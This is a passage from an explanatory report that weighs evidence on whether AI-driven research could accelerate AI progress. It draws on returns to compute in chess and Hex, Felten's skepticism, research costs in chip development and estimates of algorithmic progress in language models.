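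This also makes it hard to say how much more efficient chess programs have become. Suppose a new program is 400 points stronger than an old one on the same computer. If the old program gains 70 points per doubling of compute, it needs about 50 times as much compute to catch up. If it gains only 14 points per doubling, it needs about 400 million times as much, and it may never catch up. The efficiency gain therefore depends heavily on the level of play at which we compare the programs. Researchers at Epoch AI have nevertheless estimated the returns to research effort, r, at about 0.8 for chess programs, a little below the threshold for acceleration.

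### Training compute and playing compute in Hex

Classic chess programs use most of their compute while they play. AI models also use a great deal in training, and a study of the board game Hex shows how the two uses are related. In Hex, players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones chose Hex because its difficulty is easy to adjust and its simple rules make it easy to run many games at once on a graphics chip. An existing program can play perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could measure how far each model was from perfect play.

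With very little training compute, the models played no better than random. Then, on every board size, they improved by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute until they reached perfect play. There were no sudden jumps that might have suggested a key insight.

On the rising part of the curve, a model with twice as much training compute as its opponent wins about two-thirds of the time. A slope of exactly 500 points gives 70%. Jones compares this to a game where players draw random numbers and the highest wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps more compute gives a model a bigger pool of strategies, and the model with the best strategy wins. Jones acknowledges that the match may be a coincidence.

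*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In both, each doubling of compute adds about the same number of Elo points, at least over the range the researchers tested.

Jones also varied how much the models searched while playing. A model trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the playing compute. For example, a model with 10 units of compute for training and 150 for playing would be about as strong as one with 100 for training and 10 for playing. This no longer holds once the model is hardly searching.

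An exchange rate like this would matter for AI research because a company trains a model once but may run millions of copies. If the same rate applied to AI systems that do research, a model trained with ten times as much compute could do the same work with a fifteenth of the compute per copy, so the same chips could run 15 times as many copies. Hex is much simpler than research, so the true rate could be very different.

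### Felten's argument from chess

In January 2018, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used the record of computer chess to argue against an intelligence explosion, in a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He pointed out that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years. Over the same period computing capacity had grown exponentially, and he thought algorithms had improved at a similar pace, so exponential growth in the inputs had produced only linear growth in ratings.

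Felten then asked what would happen if designing better machines were like chess. Each doubling of a machine's intelligence would add only a fixed amount to its ability to design the next one. If *I* is intelligence, this gives

increase in I per year = log(I)

After T years, intelligence would be roughly T × log(T). With natural logarithms, this is about 23 at T = 10, 461 at T = 100 and 6,908 at T = 1,000. The growth rate would fall from about 14% a year at T = 10 to 1.2% at T = 100 and 0.1% at T = 1,000. This would be a stall, even though intelligence would keep rising, and by more each year than the year before.

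Felten admits that nobody knows whether machine design works this way, but he finds it very plausible because of what he knows about computational complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require. He concludes that people who predict an explosion have to explain why machine design would be different. The equation resembles the logarithmic model from the introduction, which Yudkowsky describes but does not accept.

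### Is chess progress linear or exponential?

Some of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. Ord makes a similar point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Elo comes from the more basic Bradley-Terry model, in which each player has a strength and the odds of beating another player are the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, with constants chosen so that the numbers look like earlier chess ratings.

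The table follows an imaginary program that gains 50 Elo points a year, the historical rate that Felten gives, while its opponent never improves.

| Years | Elo lead | Points won per point lost | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games. The program's Elo rises linearly, its odds grow exponentially by about 33% a year, and its expected score soon gets close to its maximum.

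The choice of scale also changes how we describe the returns to compute. Doubling the odds of winning takes 120 Elo points. At 73 points per doubling of compute, the average in the historical data, strength measured by those odds rises in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.6. Equal additions of compute yield less and less, but every doubling multiplies strength by about 1.5. In Hex, a slope of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute gives a power of 1.25, so strength rises faster than compute.

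Some kinds of diminishing returns remain when the scale changes. For Houdini, doubling compute multiplied the odds by 5.7 at first and by only 1.6 at the end, so the gains shrink on both scales.

In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), Felten agrees with his readers that any straight line can become an exponential curve on another scale, and that the two rating systems make the same predictions. But he argues that Elo is the more natural measure of chess skill. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the US Chess Federation uses it to sort players into classes 200 points wide.

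This is a reasonable way to sort chess players, but it does not measure how much more useful a stronger player would be at anything else. We also can't use the argument about scales to determine whether there will be an explosion. Ord shows that if one measure of a system reaches infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm. The choice of scale often affects whether growth counts as faster than exponential, but it doesn't affect whether growth becomes infinite unless one scale has a ceiling that the other lacks.

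In Felten's own model, the apparent rate of progress depends on the scale. On his scale, intelligence reaches about 23 at T = 10 and 60 at T = 20. The exponential of his measure is T raised to the power of T, which is about 10 billion at T = 10 and 10²⁶ at T = 20. On this second scale, the same machines seem to improve faster than exponentially, but they take just as long to reach any given level of ability. Neither measure becomes infinite at any finite date.

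### Which scale matters for research?

A much more important assumption in Felten's model is that research speeds up with intelligence in the way that Elo rises with compute. The prediction depends on this claim about how research works. If research instead sped up as the 0.6 power of intelligence, as chess strength on the odds scale does with compute, intelligence would grow roughly as T to the power of 2.5. That is much faster than T × log(T) but still slower than exponential. With a power of exactly 1, which means winning two-thirds of games with twice the compute, growth would be exponential. With the power of 1.25 from Hex, growth in the model would reach infinity at a finite date.

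We can't learn from these games which power is right for research. We need to know how much faster algorithms improve when AI gets better, but a chess rating on either scale measures how often one player beats another. A small advantage can win nearly every game, but in research it might produce only slightly more output, or it might allow a researcher to solve a problem that nobody else could.

There is good reason to think Felten's logarithm is too pessimistic. A chess program chooses one move at a time, so extra compute can only go into that move, whereas a research team can work on several problems at once. If twice as much compute runs twice as many AI researchers on separate problems, they should do up to twice as much research, even if none of them is smarter. Even with some duplicated effort, this is far more than a logarithm gives once the workforce is large.

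But this reply covers only the researchers' work, and the problems may also get harder. Thompson and colleagues report that when the oil company BP used ten times as much computing power, its drilling success rate rose by 43 percentage points. With computing power fixed, the rate fell by 14 points a year because the easier wells were running out. By these figures, BP would need about ten times as much computing power every three years to keep its success rate constant. In weather forecasting, which has no such depletion, ten times as much computing power improves a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree.

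These results are closer to useful work than chess is, and they support Felten's view that exponential inputs often give linear gains. But they come from people using bigger computers to run forecasts and searches. They do not measure how quickly a system that designs better algorithms would improve, so they are weak evidence of how strong the feedback that matters for AI would be.

### What happens near perfect play

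Chess also has a ceiling, because no player can do better than always choosing the best move. Felten illustrates this with a player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves. In 50-move games, this player makes no mistakes about half the time and can expect at least a draw in those games. Even if the player loses all the others, they score 25% of the points against a perfect opponent, a gap of only about 200 Elo points.

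Felten cites Ken Regan's estimate that perfect play would be rated around 3,600. The best programs were rated about 3,400 to 3,500 in early 2018, so Felten predicted that progress would flatten within a few years on either scale. In July 2021 Stockfish was rated 3,547, which was below the estimated ceiling but well above the 3,400 Felten had given for it, although the two ratings may come from different lists. Stockfish's 2021 rating therefore shows no clear sign of the flattening he expected.

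As chess programs approach perfect play, draws narrow the rating gaps between them. Suppose one program wins 5% of its games against another, loses 1% and draws 94%. It scores 52%, a lead of only 14 Elo points, even though it wins five of every six games that have a winner. The weaker program may make five times as many losing mistakes, but both make so few that the rating gap is small.

Some of the diminishing returns in chess therefore come from the game itself and may not apply to work without a ceiling. But the ceiling cannot explain all of them. By the time Houdini reached a calculated rating of about 2,500, more than 1,000 points below the estimated ceiling, doubling its compute added only half as many points as it had at the start. Mistakes can become rarer and harder to remove long before play is perfect.

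The value of an improvement can follow a different curve from the improvement itself. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten considers tasks where AI's error rate falls exponentially. If people make errors 4% of the time, an AI that improves from 16% to 8% adds nothing, because people still do the job better. Improving from 4% to 2% makes the AI worth using, and further improvements to 1% and 0.5% add less and less. Felten takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but his model also implies that steady progress can have a sudden effect when AI passes human performance. If the task is a step in AI research, the feedback loop could strengthen quickly at that point, then stop gaining from that step.

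Ord gives a similar example to show that even infinite growth on some scale can be ordinary. As a system's reliability rises towards 100%, the average time between its failures rises towards infinity. A graph of the time between failures would look like an explosion, even though the system is only approaching perfection at one kind of task.

Research probably has a much more distant ceiling than any board game, partly because researchers can move on to harder problems. Jones's results for Hex suggest how a more distant ceiling might affect returns to compute. Each time the board grew by one row and one column, the gap between random and perfect play widened by 500 Elo points, leaving more room to improve. But a model also needed four times as much training compute to start improving, and seven times as much to play perfectly. Perfect play on a 9×9 board took more than 100,000 times as much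 compute as on a 3×3 board.

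## What does the history of computer chips show about rising research costs?

Much of the progress in chess came from faster hardware, which depended on decades of improvements in computer chips. Moore's law is the best-known description of those improvements. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast a slower doubling, every two years, and the industry roughly kept to that for decades. Despite its name, Moore's law is only a trend in how many transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) fit on a chip. It doesn't directly measure the chip's speed or price.

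### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts chip researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. At a wage of $100,000, a budget of $1 billion counts as 10,000 researchers, even if some of the money went on equipment. The paper treats the growth rate of transistor density as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each one. The growth rate stayed about the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so productivity fell by a factor of 18.

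Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary, disputes the word "harder". After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, so the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as many transistors as the first did. By the commentary's figure, this takes only 25 times as many researchers. On this view, it is odd to treat constant exponential growth as normal and then be surprised that it needs more people.

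The two sides agree that each researcher now adds far more transistors than before, but that this is a far smaller percentage increase. Measured by density, chips do not have diminishing returns in either sense defined in the introduction, because equal additions of research have brought larger and larger gains.

### The value of r for chips

The chip data in the paper run from 1971 to 2014. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21.5 times over those 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. The ratio of the growth rates is also about 5, since density grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7% (both compounded continuously).

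*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought report (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), uses a similar figure of about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of research inputs.

An r of 5 is far above the threshold of 1. Each doubling of density has needed only about 14% more research than the last. Suppose AI took over all chip research and ran on a fixed number of chips, which the company immediately replaced with better ones after each doubling. The table compares this with a human workforce that never grows. Both start at one doubling every two years.

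| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed | 100 | 114 | 131 | 150 |
| Years taken by a fixed human workforce | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Relative size of the AI workforce | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Years taken by the AI workforce | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Computer chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Progress slows down when humans do the research but accelerates when AIs do it, because ideas get harder to find slowly enough for the feedback loop between chips and AI research to outpace the rising difficulty.

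### Research is not the only input

Errors in the count of researchers are unlikely to change this result. For r to be below 1, research effort would have had to grow faster than density, which grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014.

A more serious problem is that the research budgets also paid for laboratories, materials and test production, which AI researchers would still need. If thinking accounts for half of research effort, doubling only the thinking would produce roughly 2.5 doublings of density instead of five. If it is less than a fifth, the result would be less than one doubling. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill accept that r is lower for cognitive work alone, but think it is probably still above 1. The calculation also assumes that extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. If it can't, returns would keep falling as the AI workforce grew.

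Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades without setting off an acceleration, probably because computers did too little of the research. Suppose that 1% better chips raised effective research effort by 0.1% without showing up in the budgets. This help would then account for part of the measured r of 5, and the true value would be about 3.3. The strength of the loop would be 0.1 × 3.3, or about a third of what acceleration requires. If AI did all the research, the strength would be 3.3.

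Improvements in chips also spread more slowly than improvements in algorithms. A company can install a better algorithm on all the chips it owns, but it has to buy better chips and wait for a factory to make them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill point out that factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but they estimate, based on how quickly Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled, that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. Improvements in the manufacturing process take months to introduce, and new factories take years to build. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centres, which use about a gigawatt of power, take about two years to build.

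In the table, the AI workforce finishes the third doubling in eight months and the fourth in less than five, so it would soon have to wait for factories. Because of these delays, doubling times couldn't keep shrinking indefinitely as they do in Solomonoff's model, but progress could still accelerate.

Even when a better design is ready, shortages of memory or packaging may limit how many chips companies can make. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, were the main bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, were not a bottleneck.

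Finally, chips will approach physical limits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that the current kind of chip technology could improve about a hundredfold, or fewer than seven doublings. They estimate a total improvement of about a millionfold if chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase information. That is about 20 doublings, nearly as many as the industry achieved between 1971 and 2014. Designs that avoid erasing information might go further. As chips near any such limit, r must fall, so the historical value of 5 is probably too high for the future.

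### Are chips still improving as fast?

Some of the trends that accompanied Moore's law have ended. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so each generation of chips could run faster without overheating. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, then broke down, and the speed of individual processors largely levelled off. Chipmakers instead designed chips to do more calculations in parallel, which suits AI well.

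For AI, the amount of computing a dollar buys matters more than density. Epoch AI estimates that this amount has grown 49% a year since 2023, the figure given in the introduction, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. But it rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Someone who looked only at the first 18 months might have concluded that chips had stalled.

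Over a longer period, performance per dollar rose about 37-fold between Nvidia's P100, from 2016, and its GB300, which has about 200 times the performance and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation. If we count this as nine years of progress, that is also about 49% a year, slightly faster than the 41% implied by a doubling every two years. This compares only two chips, but it shows no sign of a slowdown. To calculate an up-to-date r, we would also need to know how much research went into these chips. Research effort would have had to grow more than 37-fold over the nine years for r to be below 1.

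These figures use theoretical peak performance, adjusted so that a chip doesn't rate higher for doing more calculations at lower precision, so they may leave out some gains that are useful for AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Prices also depend on business decisions. Google's chips look much cheaper than Nvidia's partly because the estimates use what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include its profit margin.

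### How much growth comes from spending?

Better chips explain only part of the recent growth in AI computing. The table separates their contribution from the rest of the growth up to the end of 2025, using quarterly figures from Epoch AI.

| Starting point | Growth in spending on AI chips | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 16-fold | 2.5-fold | 40-fold |
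| First quarter of 2024 | 2.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 6.6-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth since early 2023 but only about half since early 2024. The shares differ because spending rose from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024.

Spending has kept growing since. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, three times the 2025 amount. In some forecasts, OpenAI and Anthropic each increase the power capacity of their data centres by 2.5 to 3 times during 2026. Their computing capacity would grow by about four times, because newer chips do more with the same power. The growth in computing power from Google's chips also came mostly from greater numbers. Epoch AI found that the chips shipped by Google's partner Broadcom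 had twice as much total computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, but there were 65% more of them, so the average chip was only about 21% more powerful.

If spending on chips stopped growing and performance per dollar kept improving at 49% a year, the computing power sold each quarter would also grow at 49% a year. That growth would still be exponential, but much slower than the recent rate of about 2.5 times a year. Sustaining the recent rate without more spending would require performance per dollar to improve much faster, which a feedback loop through chip research might achieve.

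### AI that designs chips and AI that builds them

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two feedback loops through hardware, in addition to the software loop. In the *chip-technology loop*, AI does the cognitive work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). Better chips let companies train better AI and run more copies of it, and those copies can improve chips further. In the *chip-production loop*, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running factories, so chips increase in number as well as quality.

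They expect AI to automate software research first. AI companies can collect data on their own employees' work, and software experiments need no physical materials. Chip research is more varied, and specialists pass on much of their expertise without writing it down. Chip production would probably come last because it needs advanced robots.

The later loops are slower, but Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think they are more likely to sustain an acceleration. They give very rough odds of 50% for the software loop on its own, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds assume that AI has automated all the relevant work and that regulation or conflict does not interfere.

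The high figure for chip production assumes that robots can build everything needed to make more robots. Twice as many robots could then build twice as many in the same time, so production would grow exponentially without any new ideas, and even a small improvement in technology would make the growth rate rise. Scarce raw materials could slow growth if they took more and more work to extract, but the report argues that innovation has historically more than made up for such scarcity. The available energy also limits growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth.

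The argument is persuasive about what fully automated factories could do, but it doesn't show when they might exist. It also depends on automating the whole supply chain. If people still had to make one essential part, the speed at which they made it would limit the growth of everything else.

### How weak loops can add up

The software and chip loops can be strong enough together even if neither is on its own. If both software and chips improve, the gains multiply, because better software lets each chip run more AI researchers and better chips can run more of that software. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as multiplying the strengths of the steps within a loop and adding the strengths of separate loops.

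Suppose that the amount of AI labour doubles, and that it leads to further improvements in three ways:

- AI supplies half of the research effort in software, where r is 1.2. Software improves by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 doublings.
- AI supplies 6% of the research effort in chips, where r is 5. Chips improve by 0.06 × 5 = 0.3 doublings.
- AI companies earn more and buy 15% more computing hardware at any given level of chip quality. This is another 0.2 doublings.

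The total is 1.1 doublings, so one doubling of AI labour eventually leads to slightly more than one further doubling. That is enough for acceleration, although the software loop alone would fade. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a high r makes even a little automation of chip research valuable.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues build a general version of this in their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Adding up the loops helps explain why automating only 5% of the work outside software research was enough to produce explosive growth in the simulation described earlier. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

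That last condition is important, and the history of chips doesn't show whether it will hold. Adding up the loops also ignores how long each one takes. Software may improve within months, while the benefits of chip research arrive when factories deliver new chips, and those of higher output arrive after companies have earned the money and built more data centres.

AI progress could therefore stall and later accelerate. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find fairly plausible, the software loop quickly produces an improvement equivalent to about a thousand times as much compute and then slows down. The hardware loops start slowly some time later and eventually become extremely fast. In another scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress, which continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace until automated chip production gradually speeds it up.

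## How fast do algorithms improve, and does each gain cost more?

Algorithms improve much less evenly than chips, which for decades improved at a fairly regular pace. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families, groups of methods that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average.

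In the algorithm families that improved fastest, the first algorithm needed exponentially more steps as the problem grew, and a later one did not. One example is arranging stored items so a computer can look them up quickly. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a method whose steps grow with the cube of the number of items, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one whose steps grow only slightly faster than the number of items. No exact method with slower growth has appeared since.

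The size of an improvement also depends on the size of the problem. A sorting method that takes n × log₂(n) steps instead of n² cuts the number of steps by a factor of about 100 for a list of 1,000 items, and about 50,000 for a list of a million. Sherry and Thompson found that the median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems with 1,000 items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. Hardware improved faster than the median family at all three sizes.

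Progress on these problems has slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that the easy discoveries may be gone, that some algorithms may already be as good as mathematics allows, or that researchers may have moved to approximate methods, which their survey leaves out. Only the first explanation would mean that ideas are getting harder to find. Training an AI model is itself an approximate method, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI.

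*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Most of the improvements were small, and over several years progress was fairly smooth. Sherry and Thompson probably found sudden jumps instead because they count only improvements that change how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.

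*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that directly compared the gains from better programs with the gains from better computers. Researchers tested programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, which involve finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. They ran programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better programs had helped about as much as two decades of better computers.

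### How researchers infer algorithmic progress in AI

No formula gives the amount of compute an AI model needs to reach a certain ability, so researchers have to measure it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in 2020. Ho and colleagues report that the pair re-implemented popular models and compared them with AlexNet, the best system of 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, which means algorithmic efficiency had doubled about every 15 months.

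This is harder to do for language models, because algorithms and compute have improved together and few models are directly comparable. Researchers therefore estimate how much of the improvement is due to extra compute and credit the rest to algorithms.

Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher than last year's and used ten times as much compute. If ten times as much compute adds 12 points, the other 8 come from algorithms. Compute would have had to grow another 4.6-fold to add those 8 points, so algorithmic efficiency rose 4.6-fold. But if ten times as much compute adds only 8 points, the other 12 come from algorithms, and algorithmic efficiency rose 32-fold. A small error in estimating how much compute adds can therefore cause a large error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. This method also counts anything else that improves models, such as better data, as algorithmic progress.

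Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applied this idea to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its size N (the number of adjustable values in it) and the amount of training text D:

error = P / N^a + Q / D^b

P, Q, a and b are constants. They then assumed that algorithmic progress acts as if N and D grew by a fixed percentage each year, and looked for the percentages that best fit the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add up. For example, progress equivalent to doubling N every 24 months and D every 12 months would be equivalent to doubling compute every 8 months.

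Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At about this rate, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth 22,000 times as much compute. They warn that this figure is an extrapolation and that no pair of models in their data shows a gain anywhere near as large. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so they attribute more of the improvement to compute than to algorithms.

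They also estimated that the transformer, the 2017 network design on which most language models are based, reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, with an interval of 3 to 46. That gain is equivalent to only about two years of ordinary progress.

Ho and colleagues found no clear sign that progress had slowed. When they compared the rates of progress before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020, the later rate was always at least slightly faster, but their method could easily miss a modest change. Each gain may still have taken more work than the last. The number of people working on language models almost certainly grew a great deal, and that growth can hide rising difficulty, as it did for the research team in the introduction.

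### Why newer estimates are higher

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 are at least as high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, quotes a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold a year based on the falling prices of open models. The table compares the rate from 2024 with three later ones.

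Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less compute than any earlier model. Ho's figure, given in the introduction, is a best guess based on many such studies.

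| Source | What it covers | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | First phase of training only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly the first phase, best models of their time | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | All training, most efficient models | 16-fold to 60-fold | not comparable |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

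Part of the difference comes from what each source counts. The 2024 estimate covers only the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from later phases, including those that produce reasoning models. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models alone improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as using about ten times the compute would have.

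The estimates also differ because the sources compare different models. Matching an existing model probably takes less compute than building the first model with that ability. A company can train its model on the output of a stronger one, and researchers usually count only the compute that went into the smaller model, so the efficiency gain looks bigger than it is. MIRI's range is therefore a poor guide to how fast the best models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves out models trained in this way, but its estimate still rises from sixfold to ninefold if it follows the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest scores.

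The estimates also depend heavily on how much extra compute improves a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures this within families of models that share algorithms and training data but differ in size. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data. In the Llama 2 family, ten times as much compute adds 0.46 units on the paper's scale, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grows fourfold a year. In the Llama 3.1 family, it adds only 0.28 units, which implies twentyfold growth a year. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 result as suspect but reports no good reason to exclude it.

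With so few models to compare, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If algorithms improved fivefold every month, they would improve about 240-million-fold in a year. Statistical models rely on assumptions that prevent such extremes, but those assumptions can also be wrong. Ho acknowledges that the 2024 paper assumed all companies had equally good algorithms at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

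A more concrete comparison supports a lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies algorithms improved twofold to fivefold a year.

### Better algorithms or better data?

A tenfold efficiency gain every year would also be hard to explain with inventions alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it would be about a million times as efficient. Ho points out that the two models do not look different enough to explain such a large gain.

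In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured what individual inventions contribute by removing them one at a time from a small language model. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9. The inventions partly do the same job, so each saves less compute once the others are in place, which is one way improvements to algorithms can have diminishing returns. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest of the measured progress to changes that save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

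Data is the other likely explanation. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that newer models do better partly because companies choose and create training data for the skills they care about. He suspects that the older Llama 2 would answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 far better than Alibaba's newer Qwen3, but nobody tests for that. If he is right, some of the measured efficiency gains come from no longer training models on useless material, and gains of that kind must eventually run out. But companies can also create data for new skills, so it is hard to say how soon.

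This kind of progress has its own costs. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each have revenue of around $1 billion a year, mostly from large AI companies. Any measure of research effort that leaves out this spending understates the cost of progress.

### From the rate of progress to r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares the rate of progress with the growth in research effort and estimates r for several fields, to find out whether each gain takes more research effort than the last.

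The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as in the calculation for chips. In computer vision, efficiency doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field, which doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an r of about 1.45.

This method works if efficiency and effort have both been growing steadily for a long time, but otherwise its estimate can be badly wrong. For example, the research team from the introduction kept making progress after it stopped growing at 400 people. Its yearly effort was no longer growing, so dividing the growth rates would give an infinite r, even though the true value was 1.

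Chess has enough data for a better method. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of the strength of Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers completed each day to check proposed changes to the program. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the simple method gives an r of 2.4. They then fitted Jones's equation, allowing for random jumps, to see how the pace of improvement changed as testing rose and fell. This gave the r of 0.8 mentioned in the section on chess. Only the simple method puts r above the threshold for acceleration.

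Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress for the other fields in the table. They began with a very wide range of possible values for r, centred on 1, then narrowed it using the data. Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error, and here it counts as more efficient when the AI needs less experience. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The last column shows how much research each doubling takes compared with the one before.

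| Field | Growth in efficiency | r from dividing growth rates | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Doubles every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.6 times |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubles every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.5 times |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.3 times |
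| Boolean satisfiability | Doubles every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 1.2 times |
| Linear programming | Doubles every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.9 times |

(The interval for chess is a rough calculation from the standard error of 0.15.)

By these estimates, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last in every field. In four of the five, the central estimate is that it takes less than twice as much, so AI systems doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips could keep speeding up progress. But only Boolean satisfiability has an interval for returns to research that lies entirely above 1, the level needed for this speedup. Its returns are not among the lowest, even though its efficiency doubles much less often than that of computer vision, because its number of researchers also grew slowly.

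### Does the number of researchers measure effort?

The accuracy of the estimates of r depends on how well research effort is measured. A count of authors leaves out better tools and ideas borrowed from other fields. If these inputs grew faster than the number of authors, true effort grew faster than the count, and the estimate of r is too high. But people who join a fast-growing field may be less productive than those already in it, in which case the count overstates the growth in effort and the estimate is too low.

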